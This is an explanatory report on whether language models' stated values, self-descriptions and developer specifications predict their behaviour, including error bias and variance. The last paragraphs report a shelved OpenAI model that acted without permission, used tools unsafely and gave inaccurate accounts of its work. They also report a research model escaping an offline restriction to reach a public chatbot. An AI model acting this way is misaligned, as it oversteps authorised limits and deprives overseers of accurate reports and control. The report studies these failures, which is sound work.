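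The models' choices in the dilemmas did help predict their safety on HarmBench, which tests whether a model will help with things like cyber-crime. Chiu and colleagues looked at 28 models with published HarmBench scores. Models that gave more weight to privacy (correlation 0.51) and truthfulness (0.43) tended to be safer. Models that gave more weight to care tended to be less safe (−0.48), although one might expect a caring model to refuse more harmful requests. These correlations are about as strong as those between people's attitudes and behaviour. The correlations for six of the 16 values were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one, but many of the models came from the same families and so aren't independent evidence.

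The gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends a great deal on which answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison with 24 models, but let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions. The models gave these neutral answers at least 48% of the time. When the researchers ranked values using only the remaining answers, the rankings matched choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Stated values are therefore more useful if we exclude those a model gives only because it has to answer. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models gave them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

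Asking a model to describe itself may not reveal much about that model. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24 on the paper's measure). Asking a model about capable AI agents in general worked about as well as asking it about itself. The paper concludes that models have a theory of how AI systems behave, but no special knowledge of themselves. Such a theory is useful where models behave alike, for instance in finding the same subjects hard, but less useful for tests of how they act as agents, where nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to each model.

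A model's past choices can help predict its later ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences models expressed in dedicated tests with their moves in strategic games. The models appeared to give more weight to other people and the environment in the tests than in the games, where they favoured their own payoff more than the test results implied. The researchers then used a model's moves in one game to estimate both its preferences and how reliably it acted on them, as in the noisy choice rule. These estimates generally predicted its moves in another game at least as well as the assumption that it would skilfully pursue the preferences given in its instructions.

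### Consistent errors and random ones

A model can fail by reliably doing the wrong thing, or by doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times. The distance between its average answer and the correct one is its bias, and the spread of its answers around their own average is its variance. Then

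$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

with the variance and error added up over all the tasks. For multiple-choice questions they used a version based on probabilities. For programming they gave each attempt 1 for every test its code passed and 0 for every test it failed. With a single test, the numbers work out like this:

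| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Error-incoherence describes the errors a model makes, not how erratic the model is overall. A model that passes 90% of the time has higher error-incoherence than one that passes half the time, even though it is easier to predict.

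Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since overtaken. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. To check whether this was only because harder tasks take longer, the researchers compared the longer half of the attempts at each task with the shorter half. Errors in the longer half were considerably more random, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

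In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence, the share of errors that are random, fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Larger models also made fewer errors, so they can make fewer random errors even when the random share rises. For example, if a small model makes 100 errors, 40 of them random, and a larger one makes 20, 15 of them random, the random share rises from 40% to 75% but the number of random errors falls from 40 to 15.

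This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because picking "A" or "B" takes one step, while small random differences can build up over a long task. Averaging several answers reduces the variance, as Hägele and colleagues showed with exam questions, but an agent can't do this with an action it has already taken and can't undo, such as sending an email.

The researchers conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the tasks they tested had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives suited those tasks. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the consistent part of the error would come to dominate, and the results don't show how often that happens.

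### Predicting a model from its developer's document

Bostrom suggested that if designers succeeded in giving an agent the goal they intended, we could predict what it would do from that goal. Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave in Claude's Constitution and the Model Spec, respectively. Chiu and colleagues drew their 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, respect, care and creativity, from the versions available in early 2025.

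A list like this supports some broad predictions. Chiu and colleagues found that all the leading models they tested ranked privacy first or second, and they suggest this reflects developers' emphasis on data protection. But knowing only that a developer approves of both care and privacy isn't enough to predict what its model will do when the two conflict. In one dilemma, an AI system that marks creative writing, and whose instructions cover only technique, finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported it to a human, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't.

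Researchers can test a specification by writing many cases in which values conflict and seeing what models do. Mahajan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jifan Zhang and others that did this and found contradictions and ambiguities in developers' specifications. Even models trained on the same specification resolved the conflicts differently. Where models disagreed most, the cause was often a flaw in the specification, so an observer who sees such disagreement has reason not to rely on the specification for that kind of case.

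Putting a ranking of values into a model's instructions doesn't reliably make its choices match that ranking. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. A few models then followed the ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including every Claude model tested. They also cite earlier work in which instructions improved the match by about 23% when models had three values to balance, but only about 4% when they had six.

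A model can also depart from its developer's intentions in ordinary work. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model fell short in tests of whether it follows human intent, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA in September 2026. The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

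These failures may not have been random. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", or slackening when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI faced a choice between making it more persistent and keeping it within authorised limits. Someone who knew that OpenAI wanted the model to ask permission would have expected it to stop and ask. If they also knew that OpenAI wanted it to keep going, they might have been less surprised when it didn't. Either way, they couldn't have said how often it would overstep, and the news reports give no rate.

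Mint also describes an incident on 20 September with a different OpenAI research model, which was supposed to work offline during training but got round the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.
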